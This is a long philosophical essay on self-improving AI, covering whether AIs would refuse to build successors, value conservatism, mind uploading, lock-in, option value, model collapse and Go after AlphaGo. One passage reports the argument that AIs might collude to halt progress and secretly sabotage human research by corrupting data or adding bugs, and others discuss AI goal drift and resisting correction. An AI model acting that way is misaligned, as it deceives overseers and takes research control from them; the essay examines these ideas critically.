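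An AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal, because bending metal earned it reward. Its successor, trained on the same reward, might find that casting clips in a mould is quicker and come to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the training program's standard, but by the first AI's standard it wastes metal that could be bent. The first AI could prevent this only if it could read its own goals from its parameters, a problem that people have not solved either.

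Salib then considers the order in which an AI would gain three abilities. Of the six possible orders, he thinks by far the most likely is that it would first see the danger in a successor, then become able to improve itself, and last become able to align what it builds. Ordinary people can understand why a powerful AI with other goals would be dangerous, but only a few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of about human ability should therefore see the danger before it can improve itself or align a successor. Salib predicts that, if the AIs had any say, progress would level off at about that point and people would have time to solve alignment.

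An important objection to Salib's argument is that many improvements don't change an AI's goals, just as buying a faster computer doesn't change a person's. An AI could run on better chips, add specialised tools, gather more information about the world, or make copies of itself that it deletes after each task. Salib replies that copies could be risky because large groups often act in ways that none of their members intended, and that much faster hardware could change an AI's priorities by giving it very different opportunities. These risks are real, but they are smaller than the risk of training a new system from scratch. After several safe upgrades, an AI might also be clever enough to make the riskier ones safely. Salib's argument therefore gives an AI reason to avoid some methods of self-improvement, but not all of them.

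If an AI doesn't build its own successor, somebody else may build one. A company that trains a better model usually retires the old one. An AI that expected this would do better to build a replacement that shared most of its goals than to wait for one that shared none. Salib answers that AIs might cooperate to stop further progress, perhaps by showing one another their code, and might even sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. That could prevent an intelligence explosion, but only because AI systems had secretly taken control of research policy.

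The evidence since 2024 has not favoured Salib's prediction. Claude does a growing share of the research that leads to its successors, and Anthropic's figures show no levelling off. This is limited evidence against him, because Claude works at the company's request and may have no goals that a successor would threaten. Salib sets such cases aside because his argument concerns AIs that improve themselves for their own purposes. But companies are pursuing the kind of self-improvement he sets aside, and an AI could carry out full recursive self-improvement just because its training rewarded research.

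Chalmers had already raised the possibility that AIs would decline to build successors, either because they saw that it was against their interests or because people had designed them that way. The second possibility is more useful for policy. Chalmers suggests that the first systems could be designed to assign a strong negative value to creating further systems, so that people could study them before deciding whether to go on. This would build a limit into the AI instead of into a company's rules. He calls this approach a "cautious intelligence explosion" and says it would be far from foolproof.

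### Human values that should last, and values that should improve

Even if an AI could pass on its goals perfectly, people would still have to decide what those goals should be. In 1700, slavery was legal across much of the world, and an AI that had kept the values of that time would be a disaster today. People in 2300 may see some of the values of 2026 in the same way. This is an argument for letting values improve too, since fixing them now would risk lock-in, a situation that nobody can change later.

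G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher best known for his work on Marxism, instead defended a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) gives two main reasons for this bias. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it, as when someone loves an old library and opposes knocking it down for a slightly better one. They can also value a thing because of its special relation to them, as when someone prefers the ring they were married in to a finer one. Cohen adds, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to their wishes.

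Cohen's view covers only things that have value, so it does not protect slavery. It also allows people to change their beliefs about what is valuable. Someone can hope that moral beliefs will improve and still want to keep the languages, friendships, courts and universities that are worth having now. The disagreement is about cases where the existing thing is good but the replacement would be better. Self-improving AI could create many such cases, because it might be able to design a better version of almost any institution.

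Several philosophers accept Cohen's examples but explain them differently. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who want the best overall result can explain many of them by counting a thing's history as part of its value. A new library has no history, so it may not be better than the old one. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the reason to keep existing things to people's attachments to valuable things in their lives, which hurt to lose. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) bases the reason on certain features of the things themselves, and this account is meant to avoid a mere bias for the status quo.

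If AI kept replacing institutions quickly, the reason for keeping any of them would depend on which explanation is right. Attachments take time to form, so if every court or school lasted only a few months before a better one replaced it, people might never become attached to any of them, and Quigley's reason to keep them would weaken. Sass's explanation would also give less reason to protect new institutions than old ones, because the new ones would not last long enough to build up a history. On Cohen's view, each would still have value as the particular thing it was, and its loss would still matter.

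A review of Cohen's collected essays, *Finding Oneself in the Other*, notes that his bias is not absolute. Unlimited improvement could therefore eventually outweigh it. Suppose someone gives existing things a 20% bonus because they already exist. They would keep an institution worth 100 over an alternative worth 110. But if the best available design improves by 10% with each generation of AI, it will be worth 121 after two generations, which is more than the institution's 120 with the bonus. Any fixed bonus only delays the replacement. Cohen probably did not think of value as a number, but anyone who wants existing institutions to survive unlimited improvement needs a reason to keep them that does not weaken as the alternatives get better.

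One reason an AI should not change people's values is that people should make those changes themselves. People argued and fought for the abolition of slavery, and they would have had less reason to call that improvement their own if a machine had simply altered their opinions. Chalmers has a similar worry that an AI designed to fulfil human values might change them until they were easy to fulfil. He sees a different problem with an AI that directly pursued the things people value, because it could compete with people for them.

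Some philosophers would trust the AI more. Chalmers contrasts David Hume, who thought a rational being could have any values, with Immanuel Kant, who thought some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, later generations of AI might drop their original goals because they had found better ones. Salib also considers this possibility, and notes that people would benefit if the moral truths AIs discovered matched human values. If not, people would have to decide whether to accept the conclusions of a machine whose reasoning they could not follow. No current evidence shows that more intelligence brings better values, and Salib's example of the keys suggests that an AI's values depend a good deal on accidents of its training.

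### Whether people could come along

People would not have to leave the future to machines if they could improve themselves as fast. In *Mind Uploading*, an extract from his earlier paper, Chalmers (2014) thinks people would probably have to give up their biological brains to keep up. A drug or an implant might make a brain somewhat better, but the brain would still be made of slow cells. People could replace parts of the brain over time, or scan the whole brain, load the result into a computer and improve it there.

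This route has a clear advantage for preserving values, because an emulation should start with the same basic values as the person whose brain it copies. Chalmers notes that human values are imperfect, but that people at least understand their imperfections well. He expects some differences. For example, emulations that wanted to survive might care more about other emulations than ordinary people do. Repeated enhancement could also change someone a good deal, and the arithmetic of 50 generations applies to a person who goes through 50 upgrades as much as to an AI.

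Whether the person would survive at all is a harder question. Chalmers (2014), in *Uploading*, distinguishes three methods. Destructive uploading destroys the brain to scan it. Gradual uploading replaces it piece by piece. Nondestructive uploading copies the brain and leaves the original intact.

The nondestructive method gives the best argument for pessimism. If a man walks out of the clinic after the scan, he is plainly still himself, and the program on the computer is someone else. Destroying his brain during the scan would not turn the program into him, so destructive uploading would kill him. The gradual method supports the opposite conclusion. If surgeons replaced one brain cell with a chip that did the same job, he would surely survive. It would be strange if he died at some particular cell as they replaced the rest. And if he could survive the process over a year, it is hard to see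 why he could not survive it over an hour, which is nearly the same as destructive uploading.

Prinz (2013) summarises Chalmers's view of what would happen if a person's brain cells were replaced with chips one at a time. The person would deny that their consciousness had faded, so Chalmers sees little reason to think that it would. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is continuity between a person's past and future selves, which gradual replacement would provide. Chalmers does not think this settles the matter, but he takes it as some reason for optimism. A sceptic can reply that chips programmed to behave like the old cells would produce the same denial whether or not the person was still conscious.

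Cohen's conservatism also bears on this choice. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) concludes that Cohen's view gives no sweeping objection to enhancing human beings. The view may even support enhancements that protect valuable features people already have, such as a drug that kept someone's memory from fading. But the paper argues that it could limit how people carry out enhancement. By that standard, gradual changes that preserve a person's character and relationships look much better than a single jump to something more capable.

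Nobody can upload a human brain today, but companies are already automating AI research. Chalmers thought in 2010 that AI of a non-human design might well arrive before uploading, and that now seems much more likely than not. If AI improves itself without limit in the meantime, people may be able to merge with it only after it is far beyond them. Anyone who defends unlimited self-improvement on the grounds that people will merge with AI therefore has a reason to want AI to improve more slowly.

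### Machines as heirs

Some researchers do not think that humans need to be part of what carries over. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, described intelligent machines as the children of human minds in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected them to help people for a while and then go their own way, while humanity faded like an ageing parent. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), has argued in recent years that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. He has suggested that people could think of AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them.

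Succession could be inevitable without being good. Death is inevitable, and doctors still try to delay it. Arguing that succession would be good requires some account of what makes a future worth having, and Chalmers gives one. He thinks replacing all humans with machines would plausibly be bad from the standpoint of people and those they care about. From a neutral standpoint, he sees a case that it would be good, at least if the value of a life depends on how intelligent and complex it is.

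That condition is very doubtful. Few people believe that a brilliant physicist's life is worth more than her less gifted brother's, or that she could rightly take his place at his expense. Most people do rank human lives above those of mice, but partly for reasons other than intelligence, such as richer relationships and plans for the future. A highly intelligent machine might not have these, even if it surpassed people in intelligence by as much as people surpass mice.

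A later generation of AI might not be conscious. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Chalmers believes that a machine would be conscious if it had the same internal computational structure as a conscious brain. His view gives reason to hope that brain emulations would be conscious, but much less reason to hope the same of AI systems that were never copies of a brain, and less still of the 50th generation of systems designed by other AI systems.

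Yudkowsky's further objection would apply even to conscious machines. His 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argues that a future that lost just one important part of human values could be nearly worthless. For example, minds that never got bored might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever, with no exploration, stories or surprises. He may exaggerate how bad this would be, since the repeated experience might still be very pleasant. But the objection damages the comparison between AIs and children. Children share their parents' biology and grow up among other people, so they inherit a great deal that nobody has to teach them. An AI inherits only what its makers manage to put into it, and some of that may be lost each time an AI builds its successor.

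How much would be lost if humanity ended depends partly on how it ended. If machines killed everyone, that would plainly be wrong, however excellent the machines were. A peaceful ending is a fairer test of the heirs view. Suppose people freely decided to have no more children, lived long and happy lives, and left behind conscious machines that flourished and knew more than any human ever had. Nobody's rights would have been violated, and the universe might contain more happiness and knowledge than before.

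Someone who cares only about the total amount of well-being, and who thinks machines can have it, should be content with this ending. So the argument in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* that losing future lives would be terrible gives no reason to favor human lives over machine ones. The ending might also be acceptable on a person-affecting view, because everyone who existed had a good life. On Quigley's account, the loss is mainly to the last people, who would know that soon nobody would care for the things they were attached to.

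The clearest reason for regret is Cohen's view that humanity is a particular thing of value, and that the arrival of something better would not make up for its disappearance. Critics may call this prejudice in favour of one's own species. But people do not usually think it prejudiced to want a language to survive when its last speakers could switch to a more useful one, and losing humanity would also mean losing every language as people speak it. Cohen's view would not justify cruelty to conscious machines or a refusal ever to create them, but it does mean that the successors' achievements could not prove that nothing was lost.

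The case for worthy heirs does not require people to disappear, because if wise and happy machines would make the universe better, they could do so with people still in it. Ending humanity would improve things further only if machines could make better use of the land and energy that people need, and that reason would also justify ending any group of people who used resources less well than their neighbours. Living side by side would still depend on goal preservation. By Chalmers's reasoning, even machines with no hostility to people would crowd them out in the long run unless each generation of machines passed on the goal of human survival.

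## Whether societies and systems could still change course

Even if each generation of AI passed on its goals faithfully, those goals could turn out wrong for a world that had changed. A good outcome therefore also depends on adaptability, which can mean that societies adjust as fast as their circumstances change, that AI systems cope with problems nobody prepared them for, or that people can reverse a decision they regret. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, AI systems might handle new problems well while people lost the ability to reverse their decisions.

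### How fast institutions can adjust

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the events of the century after 1925 happening in a decade. People would have walked on the moon in 1929. The first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

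If human thought had sped up too, the same history would just have happened faster. But people can't think ten times as fast, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a second comparison, in which technology advances at its real historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Politics would have the same problem. With technology moving ten times as fast, a four-year term would span 40 years' worth of change at the old rate, and a law that took three years to pass would be 30 years' worth of change out of date.

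MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. So total research effort would surge once AI contributed about as much as people. They expect drug development to speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

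Anthropic thinks the change would feel slower to most people than it looked from inside a laboratory. Even with more intelligence, people could not learn a drug's long-term effects in advance, hold an election before the constitution allows it, or "turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend". This is reassuring about daily life, but elections are also how people correct their governments, and trust lets rivals make agreements. If elections and the building of trust keep their old pace while AI research speeds up, life could feel normal even as people's means of correcting the laboratories fall further behind.

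Computer security already has this problem. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find weaknesses in the world's most important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones. Anthropic says the main delay for defenders is now fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them.

Institutions can speed up to some extent. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work or aren't safe. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests, so that they can use the simulations as soon as the technology is good enough. Drugs with larger effects would also need smaller trials. According to Axios, Jack Clark has asked how society could widen the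 "very, very narrow pipes" for new drugs before AI fills them.

Some delays have little to do with science. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A government can easily change one such rule in normal times, but finding and changing hundreds of them during an upheaval is much harder. How well a society adjusts to fast AI progress therefore depends a good deal on what it did beforehand.

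### How training can narrow a system

AI systems that improve themselves get better at whatever their training rewards. In the process, they may lose abilities that nobody is measuring but that would be needed if the world changed.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates one way this can happen. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, gets no 2s, and then reweights the die to match those ten rolls. The die will never show a 2 again. The chance of missing the 2 in ten rolls is about 16%, but the chance of missing at least one of the six numbers is about 73%. Each further round can lose more numbers, and none can come back, so the die eventually shows only one number.

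A language model that trains on its own writing can lose rare words and ideas, a problem researchers call model collapse. *Break Step* (2026), a study of its causes, mentions earlier experiments in which models began to repeat phrases within ten generations.

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, looked for a similar decline in models that write programs and asked whether reviewing the programs would prevent it. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of tasks, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and they trained the next version on that selection. One filter let everything through. Another accepted only programs that compiled, meaning the computer could read them as valid code. A third had the model score its own programs and kept the top quarter. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small model, solved problems in two standard programming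 tests.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Before any retraining | 45.1% | 69.8% |
| Five rounds, all programs | 4.9% | 8.5% |
| Five rounds, only programs that compiled | 10.4% | 14.8% |
| Five rounds, only programs the model rated highly | 14.6% | 8.2% |

The model's own review gave the best result on one test and the worst on the other. By the fifth round, only 32% of the programs it let through passed a basic check that they could run, compared with 33% with no review and 90% with the compile filter. In the clearest case of failure, a model's approval scores rose while its programs got worse. Song and colleagues explain this by proving that if a reviewer gives the same score to everything the model tends to write, choosing by score has no effect.

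The paper concludes that stable self-training needs checks from outside the model, but its experiment supports this only in part, because the outside checks failed too. Compiling is a very weak check, since a program can compile and still give the wrong answer. A stronger check might have worked better. The models were also tiny by current standards. The tests measured the programs' correctness but not their variety, so the claim that variety shrinks comes from the paper's mathematics.

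Other research suggests that developers can avoid the worst of this. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a finding that models do not collapse if developers add AI-written data to the original human data instead of replacing it. *Break Step* traces the fast loss of variety in its own experiments to software that reused the same random numbers in every generation. With fresh random numbers, all seven models that had previously lost variety kept it. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions later analyses in which severe collapse depends on strong assumptions. Recursive training can go badly wrong, but the risk is much lower for a company that keeps its human data and checks results properly.

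A good check can also narrow the range of methods a system uses. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) studies training that rewards a model for answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. This training makes models better at reasoning but often makes their reasoning less varied. Suppose a model knows two correct methods and uses one 95% of the time and the other 5%. If it tries a problem eight times, there is a 66% chance that it never uses the rarer method. When that happens, training rewards only the common method, and the other becomes rarer still.

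The score doesn't fall when this happens, because both methods are correct. Losing the rarer method matters later, on problems that only it can solve. Li and colleagues reduced this loss by storing varied solutions from the original model and replaying them whenever training began to suppress them. This helps preserve the original model's methods but doesn't add new ones.

The score can also go out of date, so an automated laboratory could show steady progress for years on a measure that no longer matters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their survey classifies systems by what they improve and who checks the improvement, and takes each system's objective as given. It does not cover whether that objective is still the right one.

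### Searching without a fixed target

One way to keep variety is to stop aiming at a single target. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, contrast two ways for a computer to look for better designs. In directed search, people specify a goal and the program optimises for it. In open-ended search, they set up conditions that reward something broader, such as novelty or survival, and let many different designs develop. (Clune is the same researcher who defends self-improving AI because of its benefits.)

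The inspiration is biological evolution, which selected only for survival and reproduction but still produced human intelligence. Human research has also benefited when people kept working on ideas that seemed unpromising. For many years, the AI community overlooked the potential of deep neural networks, which are now the basis of nearly all advanced AI. A laboratory that kept only the methods that scored best at the time might have abandoned them.

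The drawback is that people find it harder to predict what they will get. What the designers reward may differ from what they want, and the resulting agents may want something different again, like the AI that came to value keys. Evolution selected for reproduction, but it produced people who use contraception. Ecoffet and colleagues think this was fortunate, because much of what people value, such as love, justice and creativity, would disappear if everyone cared only about having as many descendants as possible. But unlike evolution, the builders of an AI have wishes that it could fail to fulfil, and its new goals could also not include the builders' welfare.

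Ecoffet and colleagues give examples of people steering such processes well and badly. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and experimenters bred tame foxes within 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to solve a problem, the toads did great ecological damage without solving it. One difference is that breeders choose which animals reproduce in every generation, and nobody could do that with the toads after their release. If this difference explains the results, it favours human approval between generations of AI, at least while people can still judge what they are approving.

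Ecoffet and colleagues avoid such firm conclusions and propose experiments, such as running an open-ended search for a while, making several copies, and letting each continue with different random choices to see how far they diverge. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) warns that early guidance may stop working as a system changes, so people have to keep updating it. A policy of letting AI improve itself without limit has no set point for these updates.

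### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Since nobody can foresee everything a self-improving AI might do, a great deal depends on whether people can wait and see. Suppose a company could launch a new system now. There is a 70% chance that the system is good, which would bring a gain worth 100, and a 30% chance that it is bad, which would cause a loss of 200. On average, launching now is worth

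0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10.

If the company waits, it pays 5 for the delay but finds out whether the system is good. It then launches a good system and abandons a bad one. On average, waiting is worth

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 5 = 65.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Launching now has a positive expected value, but waiting is better by 55 because the company can avoid the loss.

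The advantage of waiting depends on learning something. If waiting reveals nothing, the company still faces the same gamble, worth 10, but loses 5 to the delay. Waiting is then worth only 5, so launching now is better. But the information doesn't have to be very good. Suppose a test never rejects a good system and catches a bad one with probability d. Waiting is then worth 5 + 60d, which is more than 10 if d is above 1/12. In this example, even a test that missed nine out of ten bad systems would justify the delay.

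The advantage of waiting also depends on how hard the launch is to undo and how much the company loses by delaying. If it could withdraw a bad system after losing only 10, launching now would be worth 67, and there would be no reason to wait. If it loses 5 for each year it waits, it should not wait more than 12 years, even for a perfect answer.

People disagree about whether waiting would reveal anything about self-improving AI. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A delay before there is anything to study might therefore teach people little. Tests on a working system would probably teach them more, which is also why Bostrom would pause just before full deployment. Before each new generation of AI, people would again choose whether to go ahead, usually with more evidence than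 the last time. Builders working without limits would in effect take the risk each time without using that evidence.

### How a choice becomes permanent

A launch can become irreversible if the AI resists correction, but lock-in is also possible if the AI obeys perfectly. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with exact copies, which could preserve the regime's values.

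Lock-in can happen without a tyrant. Two countries might ask AI systems to enforce a treaty between them because neither trusts the other to keep its word. The arrangement would be useful because neither could back out, but it could also bind them long after both regretted it. Rules for new fields can also last because nobody can agree on better ones. The last major international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

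Opportunities to prevent lock-in can also expire. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should much prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. But both have a reason to sign only while neither knows who will win, because the winner would have nothing to gain from the promise. Faster self-improvement leaves less time to make such agreements.

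### What refusing might lock in

Defenders of faster progress can reply that better AI should make a society more adaptable, since intelligence is largely the ability to deal with new situations. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect AI to improve human reasoning overall. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. AI negotiators could examine both sides' secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. Higher incomes also seem to make societies invest more in safety and go to war less often.

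This help has to arrive before the trouble it is meant to deal with. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a small group might seize power with moderately capable AI and then control the wiser systems that came later. Governments might also be slow to use the best AI because of procurement and data privacy rules. These are reasons to develop AI for forecasting and negotiation early, which doesn't require unlimited self-improvement. GPT-4 was far from able to design its own successor.

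Refusing to go ahead can have irreversible effects too. A later change of course can't help someone who has already died of a disease that AI would have cured, or undo a childhood spent in poverty. But a society could refuse unlimited self-improvement and still use AI. Anthropic expects major changes even if models never improve beyond today's, because most of the economy has barely begun to use them.

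A temporary refusal might also become permanent. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worry that unprepared politicians would respond to a crisis with badly designed or draconian rules. They mention a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also deprive the rest of the economy of computing power. They want the government to prepare now through measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated, such as learning more about automated AI research and developing ways to verify agreements. If slowing down became necessary, they would move people and chips from the riskiest research to defences and useful applications, so that society kept many of the benefits.

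To add this risk to the earlier example, suppose waiting has a probability q of becoming a permanent refusal. Waiting is then worth 70 × (1 − q) − 5, which is more than the 10 from launching now unless q is above about 79%. If the test catches only half of bad systems, the threshold falls to about 63%. These figures assume the harm from delay is only 5. Even with a perfect test and no risk of permanent refusal, someone who put that harm above 60 should launch at once. So people who disagree about waiting may disagree more about how bad it is to leave the world as it is than about AI.

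The claim that refusal would entrench present rulers is harder to defend. Loyal AI would make them harder to remove, and so would the medicine Bostrom hopes for, since until now even the most secure dictator has eventually died. But a strict global ban on self-improving AI carries a related danger, because a government that can detect every secret training run might use the same surveillance against its critics.

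## Human meaning when machines make the discoveries

Suppose that self-improving AI stays safe, keeps good goals, leaves people free to change course, cures leukaemia and makes everyone comfortable. People could still lose something, because they do a great deal for the sake of results that AI would produce sooner and better. How serious that loss would be depends on what makes a life meaningful, which is a different question from what makes it pleasant or who pays for it.

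### Meaning, happiness and employment

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that happiness is not enough. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone could float in a tank with electrodes in their brain and feel exactly as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people had good reason not to plug in for life. They want to do things, not only to experience doing them, and they want contact with a world that people did not make up.

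Some of this reluctance may be attachment to whatever people are used to. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to suppose that they were already in such a machine and could leave. About half chose to stay. Still, if only experiences mattered, it is hard to see why so many others wanted to leave.

Nozick also described a less famous device, the "result machine", which resembles AI more closely. It produces in the real world whatever result a person would have produced. The novels it writes exist and the patients it treats recover, so there is no illusion to object to. Nozick still thought something was missing, and he found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines.

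Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) helps to explain what is missing. She argues that a life gets meaning when a person loves things that are worthy of love and engages with them in a positive way. On this account, someone who blissfully watches a goldfish all day lacks meaning because the goldfish isn't worthy of that love, and a doctor who saves lives lacks it if she feels nothing about her work. Meaning doesn't depend on wages, so a retired woman who runs a choir may have a more meaningful life than a well-paid lawyer who hates the law. The account is weakest on what counts as "worthy", since Wolf admits that she has no full theory of what makes a thing worth loving and relies on examples that most people accept.

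An earlier essay of hers, *The Meanings of Lives* (2007), describes a scientist who devotes his life to a medical problem, but somebody else announces the breakthrough a few weeks before his own research would have reached it. Wolf uses the case to suggest that a meaningful life needs at least some success. Her scientist was unlucky, and he learned only at the end that someone else had solved the problem first. If a machine could solve any such problem in a second, every scientist would know from the start that it could get there before them.

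### From losing jobs to losing the need for effort

If machines make the discoveries, people could lose being needed, achieving difficult things, understanding the world, or having a say in the future, and they could lose any one of these without the others. If a machine replaced a village's only doctor, her patients might be healthier, but they would no longer need her. Mountaineers achieve something difficult although nobody needs them to. A student who follows a proof understands something about the world without having achieved much. A citizen can have a say in the future without discovering or understanding a great deal, although gradual disempowerment could take that say away even from people who were getting richer.

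In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks how much meaning would remain in human life if everything went right. He distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, nobody needs to do paid work, but people still have to exercise to be fit, study to learn, and bring up their own children. Many retired people already live like this, and so did most aristocrats. In deep redundancy, people have almost no practical need to make any kind of effort. Tiny machines could condition their muscles while they slept, and AI could edit new knowledge straight into their brains.

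Most older utopias go no further than the first degree. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that they still have sickness and scarcity, but better hospitals and a fairer government to deal with them. Bostrom's utopia has no such problems. He compares its inhabitants to a greyhound that has finally caught the mechanical lure and has to work out what to do with it.

The term "shallow" may understate what people get from their jobs. Agatonović (2025), in a paper on Bostrom's book, points out that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation. For someone whose only chance to become good at something was their trade, losing it could be a deep loss even if they still had to do other things for themselves, such as cooking. But people can practise a trade without an employer, at least while its results are still of some use. Deep redundancy is the harder test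 because it removes that use as well.

### Chosen obstacles

One answer is that people could set themselves challenges. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The quickest way for a golfer to get the ball into the hole would be to carry it there, but the golfer accepts rules that forbid this because without them there would be no game. Suits argued that in a world where nobody had to work, every activity still worth doing would be a game in this sense.

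He even considered the scientist, through a character who wants to pursue the truth in a utopia whose computers already hold all the answers. The character decides to work on a problem without looking up the solution, as people do with crosswords. The difficulty and the achievement would both be real, just as climbing a mountain is an achievement even if a helicopter could have flown to the top. He would probably also understand the answer better than someone who had only read it.

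Chosen obstacles work well for a problem in pure mathematics but badly for leukaemia. If a machine could find the cure in a second, a scientist who asked everyone to wait while she looked for it herself would be letting children die for the sake of her achievement. People have less right to delay an answer the more it matters to others. Chosen obstacles can therefore preserve the difficulty of research but not its importance, and on Wolf's account a project needs some importance to give a life meaning.

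Suits had doubts of his own. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the people of utopia become convinced they are only playing games and decide their lives are not worth living. The Grasshopper fears that most people need to believe they are doing something useful.

John Danaher, an Irish legal scholar and philosopher, thinks people could still live good lives if machines made the discoveries. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that most paid work is bad for people and that they should welcome its end. He worries more that machines will cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. People could try to restore the link by merging with machines, but he prefers a "virtual utopia", in which they give up trying to run the world and devote themselves to games, crafts and other pursuits. He calls it virtual because the stakes are low, and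 much of it could go on without a computer. Unlike people plugged into Robert Nozick's imagined experience machine, its inhabitants would develop real skills and have real friends.

In Danaher's utopia, the scientist could do research with colleagues for pleasure. This seems a good life, and a better one than many people have now. But she would know that nothing depended on her research, which was her main complaint. Danaher's proposal would also require people to give up steering the world, which is attractive only if something else steers it well.

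### What happened to Go

The board game Go provides some evidence on whether a challenge people choose keeps its appeal after machines surpass them at it. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his time, four games to one. Within about a year, professionals could train with free programs that played better than any human.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own move. If those chances were 52% and 55%, for example, the human move was three percentage points worse. Professionals began to choose significantly better moves after superhuman AI arrived.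 They also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and originality became more closely linked with quality.

A before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the improvement, since better coaching might have had the same effect. *Computers and chess masters*, a paper on how engines have changed elite play, describes a natural experiment that provides stronger evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The paper also cites research that puts the overall gain at about two percentage points, reached in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more.

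How much Go players learned from AI seems to have depended heavily on what they could see. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) used 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals to compare two kinds of learning material. AlphaGo's games showed players only which moves it made, while later programs let them explore any position and see how the AI evaluated the alternatives. Players learned from the later programs but not noticeably from AlphaGo's games. So a machine that surpasses people can leave them understanding more than before, provided they can follow its evaluations.

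In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, mainly their first two moves. Openings changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo, and no new families of openings appeared. Players in the 1930s had been far more inventive. This doesn't contradict the larger study, because two opening moves leave little room for novelty (eight combinations account for 90% of games) and players may have innovated later in the game.

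Beheim also found that programs that taught themselves Go without seeing any human games arrived at much the same openings that people had. This should console anyone who fears that machines will show centuries of human effort to have been a mistake. He thinks AlphaGo's play would have been revolutionary to the professionals of 1916, though it wasn't to those of 2016.

Lee Sedol, who retired three years after his defeat, is less consoled. He told Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted on a computer-chess forum by smatovic, 2026, in *Article*). According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now train daily by reproducing the AI's moves, and the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as the AI more than 37% of the time.

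In July 2026, Shin played three games against KataGo, the strongest program, with two of his stones on the board before it could move. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. He said people can make bold, unexpected moves, while the AI is "too perfect" to take desperate risks even when behind. The commentator Park Jung-sang thought people would have struggled even with three stones if they hadn't trained with AI for ten years.

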